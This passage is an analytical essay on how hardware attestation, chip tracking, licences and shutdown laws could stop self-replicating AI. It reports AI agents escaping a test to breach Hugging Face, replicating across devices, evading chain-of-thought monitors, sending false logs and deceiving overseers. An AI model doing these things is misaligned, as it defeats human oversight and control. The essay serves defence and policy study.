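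The chip makers' security assumptions suit this threat unusually well, because an AI system can't physically attack hardware by itself. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that customers have to trust the cloud company not to attack the hardware physically, but don't have to trust it to run honest software. A self-copying AI that has taken over a host is in much the same position as that untrusted software. The Fabricked attack is more worrying here because, according to Tom's Hardware, it needed no physical access and worked every time. An AI could use a flaw like this by itself on any server without the firmware update.

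Physical attacks could still help an AI indirectly. A signing key is a small file, so if a person extracted one from a single server, an AI could use it elsewhere to produce reports for unprotected machines. The maker could revoke the key, but only after someone discovered the theft.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, and proposes that organisations endorse the machines they run. Ordinary attestation doesn't reveal who has custody of a machine. The Ritual engineer notes that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so someone could run it at home and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre. Intel has published a standard that would let a company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for using it had not come out when the engineer wrote. A regulator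 who accepted such a statement would be relying on the company's guards as well as on the chip.

### Trusting the maker

Every attestation also depends on the company that made the chip. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, customers have to trust that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, ships security firmware without exploitable flaws and distributes authentic certificates. Two rival governments may not both trust an American company on all of these points. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat by compromising the supply chain than by attacking individual chips, because one hidden change during design, manufacturing or packaging could affect a whole production run.

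Outsiders can't easily check Nvidia's design because much of the relevant firmware is closed, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs the system from patents, published code and experiments. Its researchers scanned about four million locations through which the host can read an H100's control settings. In confidential mode, 1,042 of them still returned non-zero values, and the researchers asked Nvidia to explain what these were for and why they had to remain readable.

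Open designs such as OpenTitan, a security chip, and Caliptra, which chipmakers can build into larger processors, would make this kind of review easier. Ansari notes that both would let the public audit the logic behind a guarantee processor. Anyone could look for flaws in the key handling or start-up checks before a factory made the chip. But an open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, or that the rest of the chip is free of backdoors.

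To check that, inspectors would have to take finished chips apart and compare them with the design. They can do this only to a sample, because the test destroys the chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips contain a hidden change that the test always finds, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is roughly:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips were altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including one. Sampling would therefore work well against a backdoor that affected a whole production run. But if someone had altered only two chips out of 10,000, the same sample would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and two accelerators can be enough to run a copied model. Ansari also cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, which combine destructive sampling with short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring, are not yet feasible.

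### Proving that a machine has stopped

A chip that is switched off can't sign a report, so attestation can't directly prove a shutdown. If reports stop arriving, the chip might be off, broken, disconnected or running in secret.

A regulator could instead ask the owner to restart each server with a small approved program that only answers attestation requests. In the modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, virtual machines don't share accelerators, so valid reports from the idle program would be good evidence that the accelerators assigned to it were not running a model for anyone else, as long as nobody had forged the reports or broken into the program. A proof of erasure could add evidence that no model remained in memory. The accelerators would still use some power, but the regulator would get regular evidence rather than no reports.

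Checks from outside work better for whole buildings than for individual machines. Ansari cites satellite images and electricity records as ways to confirm that a chip factory has closed, and infrared images as a way to find undeclared data centres by their heat. The same methods could probably show that a large data centre had shut down, but not that it had stopped running one model while continuing its other work. Two H100s draw at most about 1.4 kilowatts, or 0.0014% of the power of a 100-megawatt site. Even in a building that was supposed to be off, inspectors could mistake that draw for lighting or security equipment. They would need to meter individual racks or go inside.

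### Is evidence of tampering enough?

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a vendor's claim that protected hardware areas are tamper-proof against physical access. The recent attacks contradict that claim. Ansari argues that regulators should expect chips to be tamper-evident (to show signs of interference) rather than tamper-proof.

Ansari's standard depends on the attacker. For companies and non-state groups, cheating only has to cost more than complying. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat any single chip, but defeating thousands would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors might find physical damage or discrepancies in a chip registry. He compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines records of nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite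 images. The IAEA can't physically prevent a state from diverting material, but the state risks discovery.

This standard is sensible for an agreement about large training runs, which need thousands of chips and take months, but it fits replication less well. A state that diverts nuclear material still needs time to turn it into a weapon, so inspectors may find out soon enough to matter. If inspectors visited a data centre once a month, they would discover tampering about 15 days late on average, which is enough time for 400 successive hops at the 54-minute pace of Palisade's chain. Two altered chips would also be much easier to miss than two thousand. The threat of discovery might deter the company that owns the chips, but it may not deter an AI that has already moved elsewhere.

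Tamper evidence would still give regulators more confidence, before an emergency, that the chips' reports and off-switches would work when needed. It matters less against an AI acting alone, which has to break in through software and would leave no broken seal. Against that threat, the chip's software protections need to hold for at least as long as people take to respond.

Faster electronic evidence could close part of the gap. If every server had to send a valid report every ten minutes, a regulator could learn within minutes that a machine had restarted with the wrong software or stopped reporting. A million servers would send about 1,700 reports a second, which is manageable. But if one compliant server in 10,000 failed each check because of a network fault or driver problem, there would be 100 false alarms every ten minutes. An automatic shutdown would therefore need a grace period or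 a second check, and a self-copying AI could use that time to spread.

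## Which machines would such a system miss?

At first, the system would miss nearly every machine. The accelerators already in data centres have no guarantee processor or embedded off-switch, and their owners will keep using them for years. Once new chips had these features, the system would still miss chips from makers that had not agreed to add them, as well as ordinary consumer devices. In October 2026, Anthropic showed that a model with 26 billion parameters can run, very slowly, on a group of cheap TV boxes.

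### Chips already sold

CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only the development of secure chips. According to Ansari, the same researchers estimate that it would take another four years before enough of these chips were in use. If the work began in December 2026, wide coverage would arrive between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic estimate of two to five years for new chips, including the time they need to spread through the world's stock. Adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. Petrie's firmware licences could be quicker still, but somebody has to install the added hardware or the firmware on every server, and an owner can refuse.

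Part of the disagreement may be about how much coverage is enough. Suppose that from a certain date every new accelerator has an off-switch, and that owners retire a fifth of the remaining older ones each year. If total computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, the share without a switch after *t* years is:

uncovered share = (0.8 ÷ *g*)^*t*

The table assumes that there are 10 million older accelerators at the start.

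| Years after the switch becomes standard | Uncovered share if computing power doubles every year | Uncovered share if it does not grow | Older accelerators still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10 million |
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 8 million |
| 2 | 16% | 64% | 6.4 million |
| 3 | 6.4% | 51% | 5.1 million |
| 4 | 2.6% | 41% | 4.1 million |
| 5 | 1.0% | 33% | 3.3 million |

With fast growth, the uncovered share falls to 2.6% after four years, which might be low enough for an agreement about large training runs. But growth doesn't remove the older chips. If each of the remaining 4.1 million had as much memory as an H100, they could hold about two million copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which needs two accelerators per copy.

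O'Gara and colleagues warn that the pool of chips without such a switch keeps growing while the switch is in development. If computing power doubled every year, the amount without a switch would grow almost threefold over 18 months of development and sixteenfold over four years.

Older chips can also run copies of an AI after they are no longer used to train frontier models, because a copy only needs hardware that can run a trained model. The research group Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last use in training a frontier model. One of Palisade's models needed only a single A100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020.

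### Smuggled chips and makers outside an agreement

Tens of thousands of chips evade US export controls each year, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports.

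A smuggled chip with an expiring licence would stop working when the licence ran out. Older smuggled chips need no licence, and a system that relies on owners to report their chips would miss them. Export paperwork can also look fine when the buyer is a large, familiar customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

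Chipmakers outside an agreement would leave a more lasting gap. CNAS pointed out that a few allied countries contain the supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, so only those countries would need to coordinate. Ansari warns that this concentration is weakening and may not last much longer than it takes to develop and deploy the mechanisms. A self-copying AI also doesn't need the most advanced chips. Chinese companies such as Huawei already make accelerators, and a model with 27 billion parameters could run on far less advanced hardware.

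A replicating model with 27 billion parameters could even run on a gaming card. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up 13.5 gigabytes, and some gaming cards have 24 gigabytes of memory. The Chip Security Act, the main US proposal for tracking chips, leaves these cards out. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the act's supporters have stressed that it covers only data-centre GPUs. This makes sense for export control, where the worry is about thousands of chips working together, but each copy of a replicating model could run on a single card.

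### Locating a chip by timing its answers

Regulators who want to find missing chips need a way to check each chip's location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the think tank IAPS, concludes that the most promising approach is to measure communication delay. Messages can't travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the computer contacting it. GPS signals, by contrast, are weak indoors and fairly easy to fake.

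A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − signing time) ÷ 2

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's answer after five milliseconds, and the chip takes at least one millisecond to sign it. The chip is then at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, because the signal alone would take 26 milliseconds to get there and back.

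A chip can prove that it is near a landmark by answering quickly, but a late answer doesn't prove that it is in a forbidden place. The chip may be far from the landmark, the network may be busy, or whoever controls the host may be holding the answer back. If a chip answers late or not at all, the regulator has to investigate, and many of those investigations will find no more than a network fault.

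Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That accuracy, equivalent to about a third of a millisecond of delay, is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen but often not enough to distinguish two data centres in the same city.

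The method also fails if the chip's key leaks. Someone with physical access might extract the key, use it to answer location checks from an approved site, and run the chip elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their early version re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

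Even perfect location checks would not detect replication, because when an AI copies its weights to a new server, the server's chips stay where they are and keep the same registered owner. A hijacked server in an approved data centre would pass every location check. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is, who has access to it and what they do with it.

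Export controls have run into a similar problem with remote access. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres without moving them, a loophole the Commerce Department addressed with an interim rule on 16 November 2026.

Location records would be more useful after an alarm. If investigators knew that a certain chip was running a copy, they would still need to find the building it was in. A location accurate to within 20 miles would narrow the search, and a register of owners could help them identify the building.

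### What Nvidia's tracking software covers

Nvidia already has a tool that checks chips' locations, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 as an optional service for managing data centres. A customer installs a program that sends measurements such as utilisation and memory bandwidth to an outside cloud service. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system uses these measurements and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

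On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for some "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department will be able to use the results in audits, and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not given a start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply.

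The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but a single frontier training run can use that many. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers alone, although none had shipped.

Fleet Intelligence would also be a fairly weak defence against an AI that had taken over a server. The program runs on the host, so the AI might be able to switch it off or give it false readings. If the AI switched it off, the server would disappear from the owner's dashboard, and somebody might notice. The tool can't stop the chip either, since Nvidia says its GPUs contain no kill switches or hardware tracking.

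### The Chip Security Act would locate chips but not disable them

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is close to becoming law. Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and periodic audits could satisfy it without any signal from the chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner could move chips out of sight before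 a predictable audit. The worry is reasonable, though the department could make the audits random.

The bill has larger gaps as a defence against replication. Its requirement applies only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, not to those that stay in the United States, and it would not make any chip stop working. According to CSIS, an earlier version would have required officials to study additional tools such as throttling and allowed them to make those tools compulsory within two years.

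Chipmakers have given mixed signals about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but it announced its own tracking requirement later that month, which makes Foster's account more plausible.

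Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to a dead-man's switch. Its value against replication would depend on how often chips were checked. If a chip needed approval only when it first connected, a model could copy itself onto it a month later without triggering another check.

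Someone would also have to follow up on the results, and an alert about a missing chip could wait a long time for an investigator. In July 2026, the Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was struggling even with its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology, as IAPS explains.

### A model running on fifteen TV boxes

All of these measures concern expensive accelerators. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published a study of whether AI could replicate on cheap devices without accelerators.

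Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* describes how researchers linked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, into a small network and ran Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B on it. The 26-billion-parameter model was too large for any one box, so each box held a slice of it and did part of the work. At four bits per parameter, each slice would be a little under 0.9 gigabytes.

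The model wrote 0.39 tokens a second, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). At that speed, a 500-token answer takes 21 minutes. An A100 running a slightly larger model could write up to about 37 tokens a second, 95 times as many.

Outside the laboratory, such a copy would probably be slower and less reliable. Few homes contain 15 vulnerable devices, so the boxes would often be in different homes, and the connections between homes would add delay. The copy would also stop whenever one box went offline, unless it had spares. If each box were online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be online at once 0.95^15 ≈ 46% of the time.

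In another experiment, the researchers tested whether small models could get themselves running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types of device, from tiny developer boards to Mac computers. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the study, reports that this step took 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one, whereas a whole replication took under an hour in Palisade's experiment.

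When each agent left notes for the next, the success rate for this step rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. If this also happened outside the laboratory, copies could get better at spreading without anyone retraining the model, and defenders who had measured only the early copies would underestimate the later ones.

The researchers tested whether a model could spread across eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. Kumari's *TVs, appliances could become launchpads for AI-driven attacks* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The devices were easy to break into because they had a debugging port open with no password. Anthropic called the result an upper bound on real-world success.

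GLM-5.2 is also far too large for a TV box. It ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device it reached. The small models did not direct the attack, so the study did not demonstrate a replicator that runs entirely on consumer devices. Shutting down GLM-5.2's server would presumably have ended the spread. A model that large would normally need data-centre accelerators, which hardware controls could cover.

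### How worrying are slow copies?

Anthropic projects that models small enough for cheap devices could reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A replicator running on such devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already suggested in September that AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" in a year or less.

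Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in an otherwise interesting technical paper (Geo News, 2026). He said that running a small model on cheap TVs does not amount to a security crisis. Jessica Ji of CSET thought it reasonable to consider the possibility of AI spreading autonomously, but said that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

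Martin is right about the results so far. No single model in the study could both run on the TV boxes and complete the whole cycle of spreading, and the projection depends on a trend continuing. But the easy break-in is a weaker objection here than it was to Palisade's experiment, whose test environment the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Cheap TV boxes are often that easy to break into. The Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million of them, and some had left the factory with the same debugging port open.

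Computing power is a more serious limit. Anthropic estimated that a fleet the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, one for every 15 boxes, but that its total computing power would equal at most about 40 H100s. A replicator could therefore get as much computing power from five ordinary eight-GPU servers as from two million TV boxes. The fleet's main strength would be its number of copies, which could try many targets at once even though each copy was slow. If each wrote 0.39 tokens a second, together they would write about 52,000 a second.

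Infections would also grow slowly, doubling over days. Going from one copy to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings, or seven weeks at three days each, compared with hours for a fast-moving population on accelerators. Seven weeks is long enough for security companies to notice and respond, but a response may not reach the devices. Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that owners often can't patch such equipment and have to throw it away.

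A replicator that needed more computing power would still have a strong reason to seek data-centre chips, or to rent them with stolen money. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* lists scenarios that Anthropic considers possible, from a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices to a capable hacking model that rapidly breaches data centres. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

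Controls on accelerators could keep such a population weak but could not eliminate it. An expiring licence or a scheduled reset might remove a copy from a data centre, but copies on TV boxes could try to get back in the next day. The data centre would have to keep them out for as long as the boxes stayed infected, which could be years.

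## Who could order a shutdown, and could the order be carried out?

The company that runs an AI model is usually the only one that can stop it quickly, and only on machines it controls. Congress and California are considering emergency shutdown powers, but the three leading proposals would all work by giving AI companies orders or duties, and none would require a shutdown switch in the chip.

### What developers can already do

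After its agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI overhauled its emergency procedure. An AI monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Axios reports that responders must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The company wants to eventually make shutdowns for severe problems fully automatic.

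The main change is that responders now have to pause after half an hour even if they still don't know what is going on. In July, they took five and a half hours after the decisive alert to start ending the test runs. One hop in Palisade's chain took longer than half an hour, so a pause could come before the first copy was running if the alert came early enough.

Responders can still decide wrongly. In June, OpenAI's staff correctly traced an alarm to a hacking test and let the test continue, and the new rule might have allowed the same decision. The monitor can't read plans that an agent doesn't write down. A pause affects only models on OpenAI's own systems, so it would not stop a copy already running elsewhere.

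Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, describes 40 simulated attacks, each of which the monitor had ten chances to catch. The monitor caught eight of the attacks all ten times and missed 20 all ten times. METR later spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

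Companies that use AI agents are often less prepared to shut them down than the developers are. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested means of shutting down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Salesforce's MuleSoft does sell an "Agent Kill Switch", which can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials involved.

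### Six steps, from monitoring to the power grid

If the developer can't or won't stop a model, other people have to. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examines how US authorities could do it. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI's electricity fast enough. They arrange the possible responses in six steps, ending with the most costly and least precise. The last column of the table is an inference about what accelerators with expiring licences would add.

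| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail | What an expiring licence would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely | Nothing |
| 2. Disconnect the AI and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about | A way to stop a known chip without a full list of accounts |
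| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control | A way to stop copies on licensed chips |
| 4. Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | A way to act without the operator |
| 5. Force others to disconnect the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's landlord | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited | A chip that halts even if it stays online |
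| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad | A chip that halts whatever powers it, and wherever it is |

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI running on machines that officials can identify. In their example, a mid-sized company licenses a private model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and collects payments it calls consulting fees. It also sends the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

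Cutting the grid connection might not stop such an agent. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they were disconnected from the grid. The operator normally controls the backup generators, so if officials cut the power because the operator won't cooperate, they would still need the operator to switch off the generators, or would have to send someone in to do it. If the fuel lasted a day, a self-copying AI would have plenty of time to move elsewhere.

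Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the realistic option if the companies involved refuse to act. A court could compel the data-centre operator to shut the building down, but this would take time. Cutting the building's internet connection might take even longer, because officials would have to reach every carrier that serves the site.

The failures in the table could also share one cause, a capable AI. It could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, take over the computers that would carry out the order, or falsify the monitoring so that nobody sees a reason to act. Expiring licences would help if the AI took over those computers, provided the licensing system was separate from them, but would not help against deception, coercion or falsified monitoring.

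Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They expect a shutdown to fail if an AI can copy itself to other computers before people detect it and issue an order.

### Last resorts against copies spread worldwide

If copies had spread around the world, a government might consider much more destructive measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND assessed three such measures that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. All three are intended for an AI that threatens human survival or the continuity of government.

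One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, and many data centres may be similarly shielded.

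Each explosion would also cover little ground at high strength. Vermeer puts the area at about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take:

15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 detonations

The explosions would have to be spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between them, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for a first strike. The explosions would also damage the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. An AI with backups or shielded equipment might recover before people did.

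The second option is to shut down the internet by disrupting the systems that route data and look up addresses, or by physically disconnecting key equipment. This could make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate, but data could take many alternative routes, and a shutdown would severely disrupt essential services. A copy with its own weights would also keep running offline.

The third option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI. Vermeer considers this more targeted but speculative, and warns that people could lose control of these programs too. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable and that governments should put most of their effort into preventing such a situation. An expiring chip licence seems less drastic than these options, but it would have to be in place years before the emergency.

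Governments would also have to decide who was responsible for an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as widely as in the scenario. Participants also called for a detailed plan before any crisis.

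A chip switch would make it less urgent for a government to identify the attacker when the infected machine is in its own country, because stopping that machine is sensible whoever started the attack. But if the government stopped thousands of chips in another country, that country's government might see the shutdown itself as an attack.

### A shutdown that went too far

The US government has already caused one shutdown of advanced AI models, using export controls rather than a kill switch. In June 2026, it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, allowing the model to find software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. The Commerce Department responded by imposing export controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

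The controls, dated 12 June, barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and that access returned the next day.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that this episode shows why the government needs a purpose-built power, because it had to use "a blunt trade instrument" that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. The episode also shows that officials can get models taken offline when the developer cooperates. It is much weaker evidence of whether they could do so if the developer refused or if copies were running outside its control.

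### What the three proposals would do

Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, in July 2026. The table compares it with the two other main proposals.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a shutdown | Who must act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Loss of control, interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitors, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage | Large companies that offer their models to others | In a House committee |
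| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgement that its system has become uncontrollable | Developers that sell advanced models in the United States | Blocked from a fast-track Senate vote; separate House bill introduced |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Developers of advanced models | Not binding; would need legislation |

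The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the most detailed proposal, would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off particular users or shut the whole system down. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving a service that depends on it to an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

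After receiving an order, a company would have to preserve the model's weights, notify users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, for example through telemetry or an on-site inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

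Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. This objection does not fully apply to H.R. 9917, which names the official and lists the triggers. But one trigger is very broad. A model would count as out of control if it pursued any goal its developer or operator did not intend, which could include fairly ordinary malfunctions.

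The bill also has gaps that matter for replication. It covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year. In the Brown paper's example, the mid-sized company would probably earn too little to be covered, while the original developer would be unable to stop the agent.

The bill also excludes events during structured testing, so an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which began in such a test, would apparently not trigger the emergency power, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI could face the argument that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) as taking place in a controlled environment. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems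 that companies offer to others, and that OpenAI had not released one of the models involved.

Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledges in an article published by his office that the bill would not affect open-weight models. It therefore would not cover the Qwen models that Palisade's agents installed. Even for a private model, the order goes to the company, which can't shut down a copy on somebody else's server.

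By late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. House Democrats have since elected him caucus chair, so he will have more influence over the agenda when they take control of the House in January.

The AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to shut down an AI with its developer. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass it in the Senate on 16 September without a full debate, but Senator Rand Paul objected. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. On 24 September, Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced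 a House bill with the same name. Leaving the switch with the developer avoids giving the government a new power, but it doesn't help if the developer won't act.

California's proposal would let the state order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This is a reversal for Governor Gavin Newsom. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

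UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the immediate danger had passed. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's emergency services office would investigate afterwards.

The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, though a fast-moving AI could still make dozens of successive hops in that time. California's legislators return on 7 December and could then propose a bill. A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act could block the reporting rule. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in incident reporting, audits and risk transparency, although one of its sponsors now wants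 to keep state laws that are more protective.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI instead of how to stop it. The criticism applies to all three of these. Each could speed up the first four steps in the earlier table when a company has both control and a duty to act, but none would help much with a copy on an unknown machine.

### The case for a power in the chip

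A chip that needs regular permission to run would fill part of that gap, because it would halt when permission lapsed, even in a machine nobody had found. Officials could also stop a known accelerator without the building operator's cooperation, even if the building had backup power.

Refusing a licence to one server could also do less damage than alternatives such as a power cut, because the rest of the data centre would keep running. Anthropic's customers might have lost less in June if the authorities had been able to target particular machines, although that would not have solved the problem of checking nationality.

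A dead-man's switch takes effect only when the current licence runs out, and the AI might block an off signal, so their speed advantage is smaller than it looks. If the data centre cooperates, disconnecting the server by hand may well be quicker than either.

The better argument for a chip switch is therefore that it can stop a hidden copy of an AI in another country. That reach also makes people afraid of it, because the same switch can shut down that country's lawful chips.

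### Misuse, stolen keys and mistakes

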